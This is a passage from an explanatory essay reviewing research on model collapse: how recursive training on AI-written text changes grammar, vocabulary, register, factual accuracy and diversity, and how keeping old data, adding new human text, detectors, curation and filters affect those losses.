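| Irregular past tense ("went") | 2 | −52% |
| Adverbial clauses | 2 | +2% |
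| Subjunctives ("if I were you") | 3 | −53% |

A forum reader would see this as a change of register. Questions and exclamations nearly disappeared, while the connectives and hedges typical of cautious essays became more common. These models had no post-training, so recursive training can produce some of the habits associated with assistants without any raters.

Liu explains the pattern with the "structural depth hypothesis". A feature's depth is the number of nested grammatical relations a sentence needs to contain it. A writer can drop "however" into almost any sentence, so its depth is 0. A question usually requires a different word order and often an extra verb, and Liu gives it a depth of 2. If a model completes each step with probability p, it produces a feature of depth d with probability of roughly p^d. If p is 0.9, the probability is 90% at depth 1 and 73% at depth 3. The next model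 learns from text in which the deeper features are already too rare, and the shortage grows.

In GPT-2, the average change became more negative with depth, from +25% at depth 0 to −10%, −47% and −53%. But the features varied so much that the correlation between depth and rate of decline was only 0.373 (p = 0.14), which means a correlation at least this strong would appear about 14% of the time if depth had no effect. In three shorter runs with different random seeds, it was between 0.09 and 0.18.

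The other four models gave correlations between 0.50 and 0.71, and all five together gave 0.54. This is much better evidence, though it counts the same 17 features five times, and the three Pythia models share their pretraining data. A feature's initial frequency was a weaker predictor of what happened to it (0.225), which fits poorly with the simplest theory of collapse, in which rare things disappear because samples miss them.

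Liu also ran a control in which GPT-2 trained on fresh human web text in every generation instead of its own output. The correlation with depth was 0.039 (p = 0.88). With only 17 features, the difference between 0.373 and 0.039 could be due to chance, so the individual features are more informative. The fastest-declining feature in the control would lose about 20% over ten rounds, far less than the 92% fall in question marks. But the fastest-growing feature would gain about 58%, more than hedges gained in the main experiment. The control therefore shows that self-training caused the steep losses, but leaves some doubt about the smaller gains.

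Exclamation marks are another problem for the hypothesis, because they have a depth of 0 but fell more than any other feature. Liu suggests that GPT-2 wrote too few of them, about 1.03 per 1,000 tokens, for growth to start. But it wrote only 1.16 hedges per 1,000 tokens, and those increased. All 32 prompts were also the beginnings of plain statements, which discourage questions and exclamations, so Liu treats the falls in both as upper limits. Leaving out both features made the pooled correlation slightly stronger.

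The larger models also don't support the idea that deep grammar "dies". In Pythia-2.8B, features of depth 0 rose by 345% on average, while those of depth 2 fell by just 3%. Question marks increased by 44% in Pythia-1.4B, which drifted towards forum-style text full of brackets. Across models, simple markers such as "however" consistently became more common relative to everything else.

Some common measures of complexity hide these changes. As GPT-2 lost its questions and passives, its words became longer, its sentence trees became deeper, and the share of distinct words in each 100-word stretch rose from 89% to 98%. Liu calls this a paradox and argues that the sentences only looked complex, because the model was chaining simple parts together. That slightly overstates the case, since the number of embedded clauses per sentence rose by a third, and Liu's own example of a shallow sentence from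 generation 10 contains an embedded question ("how quickly humans can adapt"). It is safer to say that the text became more like an essay.

### Fewer words, used more evenly

*Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) explains how a model can lose vocabulary while the share of distinct words goes up. Richness is the number of different words in a text, and evenness is how equally the text uses them. Suppose a forum has 100 replies, of which 91 are "lol" and nine are unique, and a model replaces them with five stock replies, used 20 times each. Diversity falls if measured by the number of different replies, which drops from ten to five, but rises if measured by the chance that two replies picked at random will match, which drops from about 83% to 20%.

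Srivastava trained GPT-2 on its own output for nine rounds, with prompts from English literature, and repeated the series with five random seeds. At a temperature of 1, samples of 13,000 words contained 24% fewer different words at the end than at the beginning. But the model used the most common words less often, and "the" fell from 4.9% of all words to 1.8%. Its perplexity on Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, which it had not trained on, rose to 3.8 times its initial value.

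This explains the rising figure in Liu's experiment. A 100-word passage repeats few words apart from common ones like "the", so a model that uses "the" less will have a higher share of distinct words even if it no longer produces thousands of rare ones. In Srivastava's runs, the share of distinct words in 100-word stretches rose from 75% to 84% while the vocabulary of the whole sample shrank by 43%. The later model used more distinct words than the original in samples of up to 1,000 words, so a researcher who examined only a handful of posts would conclude that the model had become more varied.

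The sampling temperature can reverse the change in vocabulary size. At 0.7, the vocabulary shrank by 95% and word use became less even. At 1.25, the vocabulary grew by 172%, but perplexity on the novel rose 45-fold, so the extra words didn't indicate better writing. A smaller vocabulary isn't always a sign of damage either. When Srivastava fine-tuned GPT-2 on human-written text, the model also lost vocabulary and used its remaining words more evenly, but its perplexity on the novel improved. A model that adapts to one genre should drop some words that are unnecessary in that genre.

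### The order in which expressions disappear

The models in these experiments are tiny by current standards. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, and applied a theory from research on how human languages change. When people learn an artificial language from one another in a chain, each learner tends to forget exceptions and extend rules, so the language becomes more regular. A model that trains on an earlier model's output is like a learner in that chain.

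In each of ten generations, the model wrote 50,000 passages and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them. They tracked 50 kinds of grammatical construction. Those that depend on what the speaker is doing in a conversation disappeared first, after an average of 4.2 generations. These include rhetorical questions ("who even does that?") and clefts ("it was the watering that killed it"), which stress one part of a sentence. Constructions such as passives and comparatives lasted an average of 6.1 generations, and basic sentence patterns lasted 8.7.

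Losing rhetorical questions early is bad for informal replies, which use them to complain, tease and disagree. But most of the constructions that disappeared early were also rare. The rarest quarter kept 32% of its original variety, while the most common quarter kept 88%. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether rhetorical questions went early because they need a conversation to make sense or just because they were rarer. Frequency also predicted survival much better here (a correlation of 0.73) than in Liu's experiment. The two studies counted different features in different models, so their disagreement about frequency remains unresolved.

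The findings on verbs are more consistent. Irregular past-tense forms fell by 43% in English. Uncommon ones changed first, with "wringed" replacing "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the tenth. Liu also found that regular past tenses rose while irregular ones fell. Liu assigned irregular verbs a greater depth because they tended to occur in embedded clauses, but a general preference for regular forms could also explain the result.

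Guo, Wu and Yiu also found that the exponent in Zipf's law, which measures how steeply frequency falls from common words to rare ones, dropped from 1.07 to 0.82 in Llama 2. They interpret this as a loss of rare words. But a lower exponent by itself means a more gradual fall, which fits the more even usage Srivastava measured.

Some aspects of the language improved before they got worse. The researchers scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without filtering, this score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. A smaller rise also occurred when they started from artificial text that was already completely regular, so the model was not simply cleaning up messy data. A developer who checked only the first few generations might think recursive training was making the writing tidier.

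### Tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia

The main results so far all come from closed loops, and none of the text comes from social media except the WritingPrompts stories. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real conditions by adding new human text in every round and using two collections of tweets, two of Reddit posts and one of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia.

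The researchers fine-tuned the first model on 8,000 human texts. The texts it generated went into a growing pool, along with human texts that no model had yet seen. The next model trained on 4,000 texts from the pool and added its own output, and so on for 20 generations. Each generation started from one of four base models, chosen at random, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The synthetic share in these experiments is the fraction of each new batch that the model wrote.

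The researchers scored 250 texts from each generation for semantic diversity and quality. On a large, general collection of tweets, the results depended heavily on the synthetic share:

| Synthetic share of each batch | Effect on quality and semantic diversity |
|---|---|
| 1/16 | Almost none |
| 1/8 | Some loss |
| 1/4 | More loss |
| 1/2 or more | Greatest loss, about the same at every higher share |

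AI detectors flagged 10–13% of the posts that their users saw on X in 2026, close to the 1/8 in this table. But the researchers fine-tuned these small models on tweets alone, so the table can't provide a safe limit for real training data. It does show that recursive training can do damage even when most of the new text is human-written.

Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, graded the quality of each text from 0 to 100. Its instructions reserved 0 for meaningless, broken-off or repetitive text, and 100 for a complex topic handled with "advanced vocabulary, phrasing, and style". This is a reasonable way to detect gibberish, but it would also give a tweet a higher score for reading like a short essay. The researchers checked the grader against people's ratings of generated stories, not tweets, and found a moderate correlation of 0.52. The falling scores therefore show that something went wrong with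 the tweets, but they don't show whether the tweets sounded less like tweets.

One set of Reddit posts lost quality and diversity, while the other set and a collection of US senators' tweets lost little. The Wikipedia result was the strangest, with the largest losses at intermediate shares of generated text. Kovač and colleagues suggest that a model learns more readily from generated text than from human text because it already tends to write that way. With an even mixture, it might learn little from the human half and so depend mostly on a small amount of generated text. A simple numerical simulation produced the same pattern, so the explanation is possible but unproven.

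To find out what makes some text more vulnerable, they divided four of the collections into 800 clusters of similar posts or paragraphs. They ran a separate 20-generation chain on each cluster at synthetic shares of 1/8 and 1/4, making 1,600 chains in all. They then used regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, to relate six properties of the human text to the losses:

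| Property of the human text | Loss of semantic diversity | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|
| More varied wording | Greater | Greater |
| Embeddings closer to a single bell-shaped cloud | Greater | Greater |
| Longer texts | No clear effect | Greater |
| Higher quality | Smaller | Smaller |
| More varied meaning | No clear effect | Smaller |
| More positive tone | No clear effect | Smaller |

These results combine all four collections. In some individual collections, more varied meaning also went with a smaller loss of diversity. Varied wording was the most consistent warning sign, with a significant effect in 11 of 18 regressions, always in the same direction. Text that expresses similar things in many ways, as much forum conversation does, therefore seems to be at particular risk.

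Regressions can't prove that a property causes the losses, so the team also tested quality directly by sorting posts into four quality levels. The highest-quality general tweets held up well until the synthetic share reached 1/4, while lower-quality ones were already losing quality at 1/8. On Reddit, quality made no strong difference.

### Do the effects spread between sites?

A real model learns from many sites at once, so damage to the text from one could affect how the model writes for another. To examine this, Kovač and colleagues combined their clusters into 200 mixtures, each with tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. The models then wrote all three kinds of text, and the researchers tested whether the properties of each source predicted losses in each kind.

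Half of the 36 possible effects within a single source were significant, but only 3 of the 72 possible effects between sources were. Chance alone would produce three or four of those at the usual 5% threshold, so the experiment gives no real evidence that, for instance, the vocabulary of Reddit posts affects how a model's Wikipedia paragraphs change.

This is encouraging for developers, but the experiment varied the human text in each source and did not vary how much of each source was AI-written. The result therefore doesn't establish whether large numbers of AI posts on LinkedIn would change how a model writes on Reddit. Testing that would require one heavily synthetic source alongside others containing only human text.

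Recursive training changed opinions as well as wording. In chains trained on the senators' tweets, neutral posts gradually replaced strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing ones, while the share of moderate posts stayed steady. The models kept writing about politics but took fewer strong positions. However, from a moderately left-wing starting point the average moved further left, and from a moderately right-wing one it crossed to the left. The same model rated both quality and political lean, so the way it classifies posts as neutral could have influenced these results.

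These collections all left out very short posts. The general tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs each had at least 20 tokens, and the senators' tweets at least 10. The Reddit collections also left out replies and kept only posts that open a discussion. So even the experiment closest to social media didn't test what happens to short replies like "i barely water it though".

### Fluent sentences, wrong answers

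Readers may not notice damage to a model if its sentences still read well. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small post-trained model from Google, on Wikipedia text that was 25%, 50% or 100% synthetic. After each round, they tested it on questions about history, geography, religion and general facts.

They describe three stages. At first the model answers correctly. Then, in a stage they call knowledge collapse, it gives wrong answers in the right format and with high confidence. Finally it stops following the question. One question asked why the Spanish went to the Americas, and the correct choice was to expand Spain's territories. With 25% synthetic data, the model initially chose this answer with 99.9% probability, but by generation 6 it chose, with 94% confidence, the answer that the Spanish were escaping oppression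 at home. With 50% synthetic data, it had switched to the wrong answer by generation 4.

Fluency outlasted factual accuracy only when some human text remained in the training data. With only synthetic text, fluency failed too. In generation 4, the model's answer to the same question included the phrase "a brutal and brutal spectacle", and its continuations of Wikipedia passages later turned into repeated phrases and then symbols.

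The stages found in this experiment are more believable than their exact timing. The experiment covers one small model and five school subjects. The starting model should be the same for every synthetic share, but in the 100% series it already got the Spanish question wrong. The team also fixed the random seeds used to generate text, which may have sped up the collapse, as it did in Liu and Han's work.

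The danger in forum replies is wrong advice that sounds right. A model could tell someone with an overwatered plant to water it more often, in the relaxed, friendly tone of a regular member. Raters who judged only whether the reply sounded human would have no reason to mark it down.

### Which sense of naturalness fails first

Variety across many outputs seems to be the first of the three senses of naturalness to fail. In the story experiment, much of the variety in wording was gone after one round of fine-tuning on human stories. This loss is also the easiest to miss, because Srivastava's models looked more varied than before in short samples.

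The model's writing probably becomes less suited to its register next. Rhetorical questions disappeared well before basic sentence patterns, and GPT-2 lost its questions and exclamations while still writing passable essays. The order of these first two failures is uncertain, because a model that stops asking questions becomes both less varied and less suited to a forum. Nobody has settled the order by comparing each generation's replies with people's replies to the same posts.

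Fluency usually lasts longest, particularly when human text stays in the mix. When 25% of its training text was synthetic, Gemma still gave well-formed answers in generation 12. But three of Liu and Han's models soon became incoherent, and in the tweet experiment quality began to fall at about the same synthetic share as diversity.

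## Whether human data, filtering and selection prevent the loss

Real training differs from a closed loop in ways that should help. Developers keep their old text, people go on writing, and filters and votes favour some posts over others. Researchers have mostly tested whether these differences keep a model's average error low, but a model can predict most text well and still lose slang and odd jokes.

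### Replacing old text or adding to it

In the best-known experiment on recursive training, by Shumailov and colleagues, each new set of generated text replaced the one before, whereas on the web new posts are added to the old ones. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* compares the two cases using small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, and TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the next model trained either on only those new stories or on every story so far, including the originals.

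When new stories replaced old ones, the models got steadily worse at predicting the original kind of story. When stories accumulated, the error stayed level or fell at both sampling temperatures tested (0.3 and 1.0). Accumulation also gave later models more text, so the team tried replacing the old stories with a newly generated set as large as the accumulated one. The error still rose, though more slowly, which suggests that keeping the originals matters. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those originals, so the experiment doesn't show whether accumulation preserves the variety of human writing.

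The researchers also proved a version of this result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If E is the first model's expected squared error, the error of the n-th model is:

replacing: E × n

accumulating: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

Each round adds a batch of data with new random noise. When old data stays, batch number i makes up only 1/i of the training set when it arrives. Its noise therefore shifts the fitted line 1/i as much, and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum of these fractions never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives the error as a multiple of E:

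| Model number | Old data replaced | Replaced by a growing synthetic set | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Continuing forever | No limit | No limit, but slow growth | 1.64 |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) supports keeping all the data, even if nobody labels which of it is synthetic. It also cites an older statistical result that an estimate from synthetic data alone typically has twice the variance of one from the real data. This agrees with the formula for replacement, which gives 2E for the second model.

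In the last column, keeping the old data stops the models from getting much worse, but the 99 synthetic batches have not helped at all. The hundredth model has 100 times as much data as the first. If people had supplied all of it, the model's error would be roughly a hundredth of E, but it is 1.63 times E.

Models can also lose details even when their error grows slowly. In the same study, a series of image models was trained on an accumulating set of faces. The later models still produced faces that varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. A language model might similarly keep making jokes and complaints but lose the less common ways of phrasing them.

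Accumulating text can also work less well when models generate at a low temperature, which makes them favor likelier words. In *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026) let text accumulate while repeatedly retraining an LSTM, an older type of language model. This was nearly harmless at a temperature of 1, but at 0.7 the error on human-written novels rose about 90 times as fast. That conflicts with the TinyStories result, where accumulation worked even at 0.3, perhaps because those stories were already so simple and predictable.

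Writing at a low temperature can make a word rarer even when the old text is kept. In the earlier example, ten generations of writing at a temperature of 0.9 cut a word's share from 10% to about 0.2%. If the outputs are instead added to the human text in equal batches, the word's calculated share of the whole collection after ten generations is still about 6.3%. But it keeps falling, because every new batch uses the word less often than the collection does.

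Benati and colleagues propose training each model partly on its own high-temperature samples to preserve unlikely choices. This stopped the decline in the LSTM but only slowed it in GPT-2, whose perplexity after 15 generations was about 980 with the method and 1,960 without it, both very poor results.

### How new human text brings words back

Keeping old text protects the words that are already in it. New human text can also restore a word that has gone. Suppose a slang word that people use once in every 10,000 words has vanished from a closed loop, and people then write 10% of the next 20,000-word sample. The chance that the word appears somewhere in those 2,000 human words is:

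1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^2,000 ≈ 0.18

The lost word therefore has about an 18% chance of returning in each generation, and an 86% chance of returning at least once in ten generations. It may well disappear again, since it usually comes back as a single occurrence. But its loss is no longer permanent, and the gap between its frequency in the training text and its frequency in human writing shrinks by a tenth each generation on average.

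Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, ran a similar test on real text. A simple model that predicts each word from the previous two trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then on mixtures of its own output and new samples from the book. Le counted as rare any word outside the 1,000 most common. These are the results after 12 generations:

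| Training text | Rare words still present | Increase in perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|
| All synthetic | 20% | 7.7 times |
| 10% new human text | 49% | 2.8 times |
| 30% new human text | 75% | 1.6 times |
| 50% new human text | 86% | 1.3 times |
| All past text kept | 100% | 1.3 times |

The 10% of new human text contained only 15% of the rare words by itself. The rest of the 49% survived because the model kept copying words from earlier human samples. The last row shows 100% because the original text always stays in the collection, but the model didn't necessarily use all those words.

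Le also repeated the experiment with OPT-125m, starting each generation from the original pretrained model. After ten generations, the training text kept 59% of its rare words with no new human text and 69% when a tenth of the text was new human text. The model had apparently learned many of these words during pretraining, an advantage the simpler model lacked.

An archive is less useful when the language changes. Forum posts saved in 2022 can preserve that year's slang, but they can't teach a model expressions invented later. Le simulated this kind of change by moving gradually through the combined text of Darwin's book and *Moby-Dick*, so that new words kept appearing as old ones disappeared. When the source passage stayed the same, it took about 30% new human text to keep 80% of the rare words that an entirely fresh sample would contain. When a completely different passage replaced it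 every generation, it took about 45%.

### Why a small synthetic share might matter

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much gloomier conclusion. They show that even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data can eventually stop improving a model. Their proof also uses linear regression. When there is plenty of data, the simplest case has an error of about:

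σ² × d/n + p² × c²

Here σ² is the amount of noise in the data, d is the number of input variables and n is the number of examples. The synthetic share is p, and c² measures how far the synthetic data's underlying pattern differs from the real one. More data shrinks the first part but not the second. With σ² and c² both set to 1, the formula gives these errors:

| Examples per input variable | No synthetic data | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
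|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

With 1% synthetic data, the error stops falling only when it is about a hundred times smaller than in the first row. Calling this "collapse" makes it sound more sudden than it is. With 10% synthetic data, the error stops falling at a level 100 times higher than with 1%, because that level grows with the square of the share.

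The theorem assumes that the synthetic data is wrong in the same way however much of it a developer collects. The accumulation proof assumes that each batch brings new random errors, which partly cancel out. The first assumption seems more realistic for style. If AI-written posts all lean towards the same polished phrasing, adding more of them will not bring the average closer to the way people write.

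Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of simple stories and another GPT-2 model's versions of them. Even moderate amounts of the synthetic versions slowed the models' improvement as the amount of training text grew. The team expected the improvement to plateau but did not train the models long enough to see this happen. A language model had also written the "original" stories, as with TinyStories.

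### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Both results can be true because they use different definitions of collapse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, a model avoids collapse if its error stays below some limit. In *Strong Model Collapse*, it must also keep improving with more data, as it would with human data. The hundredth regression model, with an error of 1.63 times E, avoids collapse under the first definition but not the second.

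Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse. Some define it by average error, which must increase at all, increase catastrophically or grow without limit. Others define it as the loss of variety, of rare data or of whole categories of data, or as the appearance of things that would never occur in real data. Another is that extra data becomes less useful. Two teams disagreed about whether the same graph showed collapse. It came from an image model whose error doubled within five generations and then levelled off. One team counted any increase as collapse, while the other required the error to keep growing.

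Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions rest on conditions that developers would avoid, especially discarding all earlier data in every round. They expect developers to keep collecting more and better data, with synthetic text accumulating beside human text, and therefore predict that average error will not grow out of control. Schaeffer also co-led the accumulation study, so this is not a neutral review, but they still expect some rare data to disappear, which is the kind of loss that matters most for informal language. They say nobody knows how much will disappear or how quickly.

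One of their arguments is too reassuring about style because it concerns only total collapse, where a model has just one thing left to write. They calculate that with a quadrillion tokens of text, people could train trillions of models in a simple closed loop before noticing the start of total collapse. A model could lose most of its slang long before it collapsed totally.

Schaeffer and colleagues also note that, to their knowledge, nobody had linked accumulation to any measure of collapse except average error. Le's counts of rare words begin to address this, but only for books and small models.

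### Giving likely AI text less weight

A developer who can't tell which posts are synthetic could use a detector to make an informed guess. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, did this without deleting every suspicious text. Their detector gives each text a probability q of being machine-written, and the chance of selecting that text for training is proportional to:

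(1 − q)^b

When b is 1, a text with a q of 0.1 is nine times as likely to be selected as one with a q of 0.9. A higher b strengthens the preference for texts with a low q. The detector was about 86% accurate on kinds of text it had not seen in training.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 and SmolLM2, a small model from the AI company Hugging Face, on Wikipedia text for ten generations. When half of the available text was human, weighted selection changed the final models as follows, compared with training on everything:

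| Model and decoding | Perplexity | Variety of wording within texts | Similarity to human texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 50 likeliest tokens | −4.5% | +3.6% | +1.4% |
| GPT-2, unrestricted sampling | −25.7% | −0.7% | +16.4% |
| SmolLM2, 50 likeliest tokens | −2.5% | +6.1% | +6.0% |
| SmolLM2, temperature 0.9 | −1.5% | +11.2% | −10.5% |

The last column is the MAUVE score, which compares the embeddings of a large set of generated texts with those of human texts. Of these measures, it comes closest to measuring naturalness across many outputs, and it improved in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the model's writing became more varied but less like people's. Perplexity fell in every case, which is encouraging, but most of the gains are small.

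The comparison also slightly favours the new method, because Drayson and colleagues drew 50% more training examples than the original collection contained, repeating some of them. The extra training may explain part of the improvement. Their models also did better than models trained after a perfect detector had removed all the synthetic text. The researchers take this as a sign that well-chosen synthetic text is useful, but the models trained without synthetic text also had much less text to learn from.

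This method would be harder to use on social media, where most replies are far shorter than the 512-token Wikipedia passages. But weighting is fairer than deletion to people whose writing a detector tends to flag by mistake, because their posts might still be selected.

### When people choose the best replies

People already filter AI text by hand. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for four versions of a comment and post their favorite, which other users then vote on. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens if the next model trains on text selected in this way.

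In their theory, a person sees K candidates and picks each one with a probability that depends on its reward, r, which stands for how much people like it. If the number of candidates is very large, one round changes the probability of a text x to:

new probability = old probability × exp(r(x)) / average of exp(r)

This formula has the same form as the one for training on ratings. After t rounds, the result is the same as training on ratings with β equal to 1/t, although nobody has given the model any ratings. Suppose a joke and a sympathetic reply to a complaint start out equally common, and people who compare them choose the joke two-thirds of the time. The odds in favour of the joke then double every round, so after ten rounds it is 1,024 times as common as the sympathetic reply.

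Ferbach and colleagues proved that if the models train only on chosen texts, the average reward rises towards its maximum and the differences in reward shrink to zero. If people liked several replies equally and nothing better existed, all of them would survive in their original proportions. But any reply that people liked even slightly less would disappear, including many that were natural. This kind of selection can therefore narrow style while maintaining quality as users judge it.

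Mixing in real data at every round limits the change. The average reward still rises, but the team proved that the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data if the share of chosen synthetic text is below 1/K, where K is the number of candidates (25% for four candidates). Larger shares might also be safe, but the proof doesn't cover them.

Their experiments used images and simple artificial data, not text or votes. In one, they kept the generated pictures that a classifier identified most confidently. They did not select for any particular subject, yet some became much more common than others. When real pictures made up two-thirds of the training data, the subjects stayed about equally common.

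Votes on social media select posts less cleanly than the theory assumes. People vote on human posts as well as synthetic ones, and a developer who keeps every post with at least three votes keeps more than just the favourites. Different communities also reward different things, which could preserve some variety. The theory also assumes that tastes stay the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets people's preferences change along with the model, and identifies drifting preferences and a collapse of diversity as the main risks. Its experiments include GPT-2 trained on news text but do not cover conversation.

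### What quality filters keep

Automatic quality filters can remove spam and gibberish, but they may keep well-formed text that is wrong. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that a public filtering process kept 95.0% of real code and 93.6% of code samples from one machine source, although 66.5% of the machine samples were defective.

That study does not cover style, but Le's experiments show that some filters can make the loss of rare words much worse. In one series, Le kept only the half of each OPT-125m model's output to which the model assigned the highest probability. After ten generations, only 5% of the original rare words remained, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. The models' writing also became far more repetitive, with 267 distinct three-word sequences per 1,000 words instead of 940.

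The filter removed rare words because they are improbable almost by definition. For the simpler model trained on Darwin, filtering by the model's own probabilities made little difference, but filtering by those of a separate model trained on human text left only 2% of the rare words. Favouring texts with rare words kept 56% of those words but raised perplexity more than using no filter, because it also kept more of the model's mistakes.

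These were closed loops, so adding human text would reduce the losses. But if a developer tries to improve synthetic data by keeping only the most typical posts, the next model is likely to be less varied. The GPT-3 filter that Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt poses a related risk for human posts.

### Synthetic text made on purpose

Developers add much of the synthetic text in current training data on purpose. They choose the model that generates it, the instructions, the source material and its share of the dataset, and they can compare different versions before training the final model. Stray AI posts enter a dataset without the developer's knowledge, so problems with them are a poor guide to whether deliberately added synthetic text helps.

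Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of text. To produce some of this text, a model rewrote ordinary web pages, either in clear prose like Wikipedia's or as questions and answers. The model also wrote new textbook chapters from keywords.

With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rewritten text by itself had no such advantage, and textbooks by themselves were clearly worse than web text. The best share of rewritten text was usually around 30%. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse with rewritten text but saw some with mixtures that included textbooks. The synthetic text was only one step removed from people's writing, so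 the study doesn't show what would happen over several generations of models.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared many ways of rewriting web pages. Each model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 21 billion tokens, half of them synthetic. These are some of the average scores on 12 benchmarks:

| Training text | Score |
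|---|---|
| DCLM, the best ordinary web collection tested | 13.8 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.1 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.3 |
| Half rewritten as lists of common questions | 14.5 |
| Half rewritten as tables with a question | 14.8 |
| Half rewritten as maths problems | 15.3 |

Rewriting pages in a more formal style did not help by itself, but turning them into exercises and explanations did. A model with only 1 billion parameters was usually good enough to do the rewriting.

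Neither study measured style. Kang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted human text from 14 parts of the Pile and from Wikipedia, but they averaged the results, and an average can improve even if a model gets worse at predicting casual posts. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks that cover knowledge, reading, reasoning and maths. A rewritten version of the basil thread might consist of the question "How much water does basil need?" and an answer in three tidy steps. That could well teach facts about basil better, but it would lose casual phrasing such as "i barely water it though".

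The omission matters because this rewriting is done on a large scale. Niklaus and colleagues report that one project, Nemotron-CC, rewrote two trillion tokens of web text, more than 20 times the size of Dolma's Reddit portion. For some models, deliberate rewriting may therefore add more AI-written prose to the pretraining data than social-media posts do by accident.

Tests on ordinary web crawls can have the same gap. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a collection of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Its developers chose their filters by training models on the results, but they scored those models only on academic benchmarks and did not post-train them. Training identical models on snapshots from before and after ChatGPT's release would test the effect of stray AI text more directly than any closed loop. Researchers could use the frequency of words like "delve" to roughly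 estimate how much AI text each snapshot contains, although people use those words too. To test naturalness, they would also need to have the models reply to real posts and compare the replies with what people wrote.
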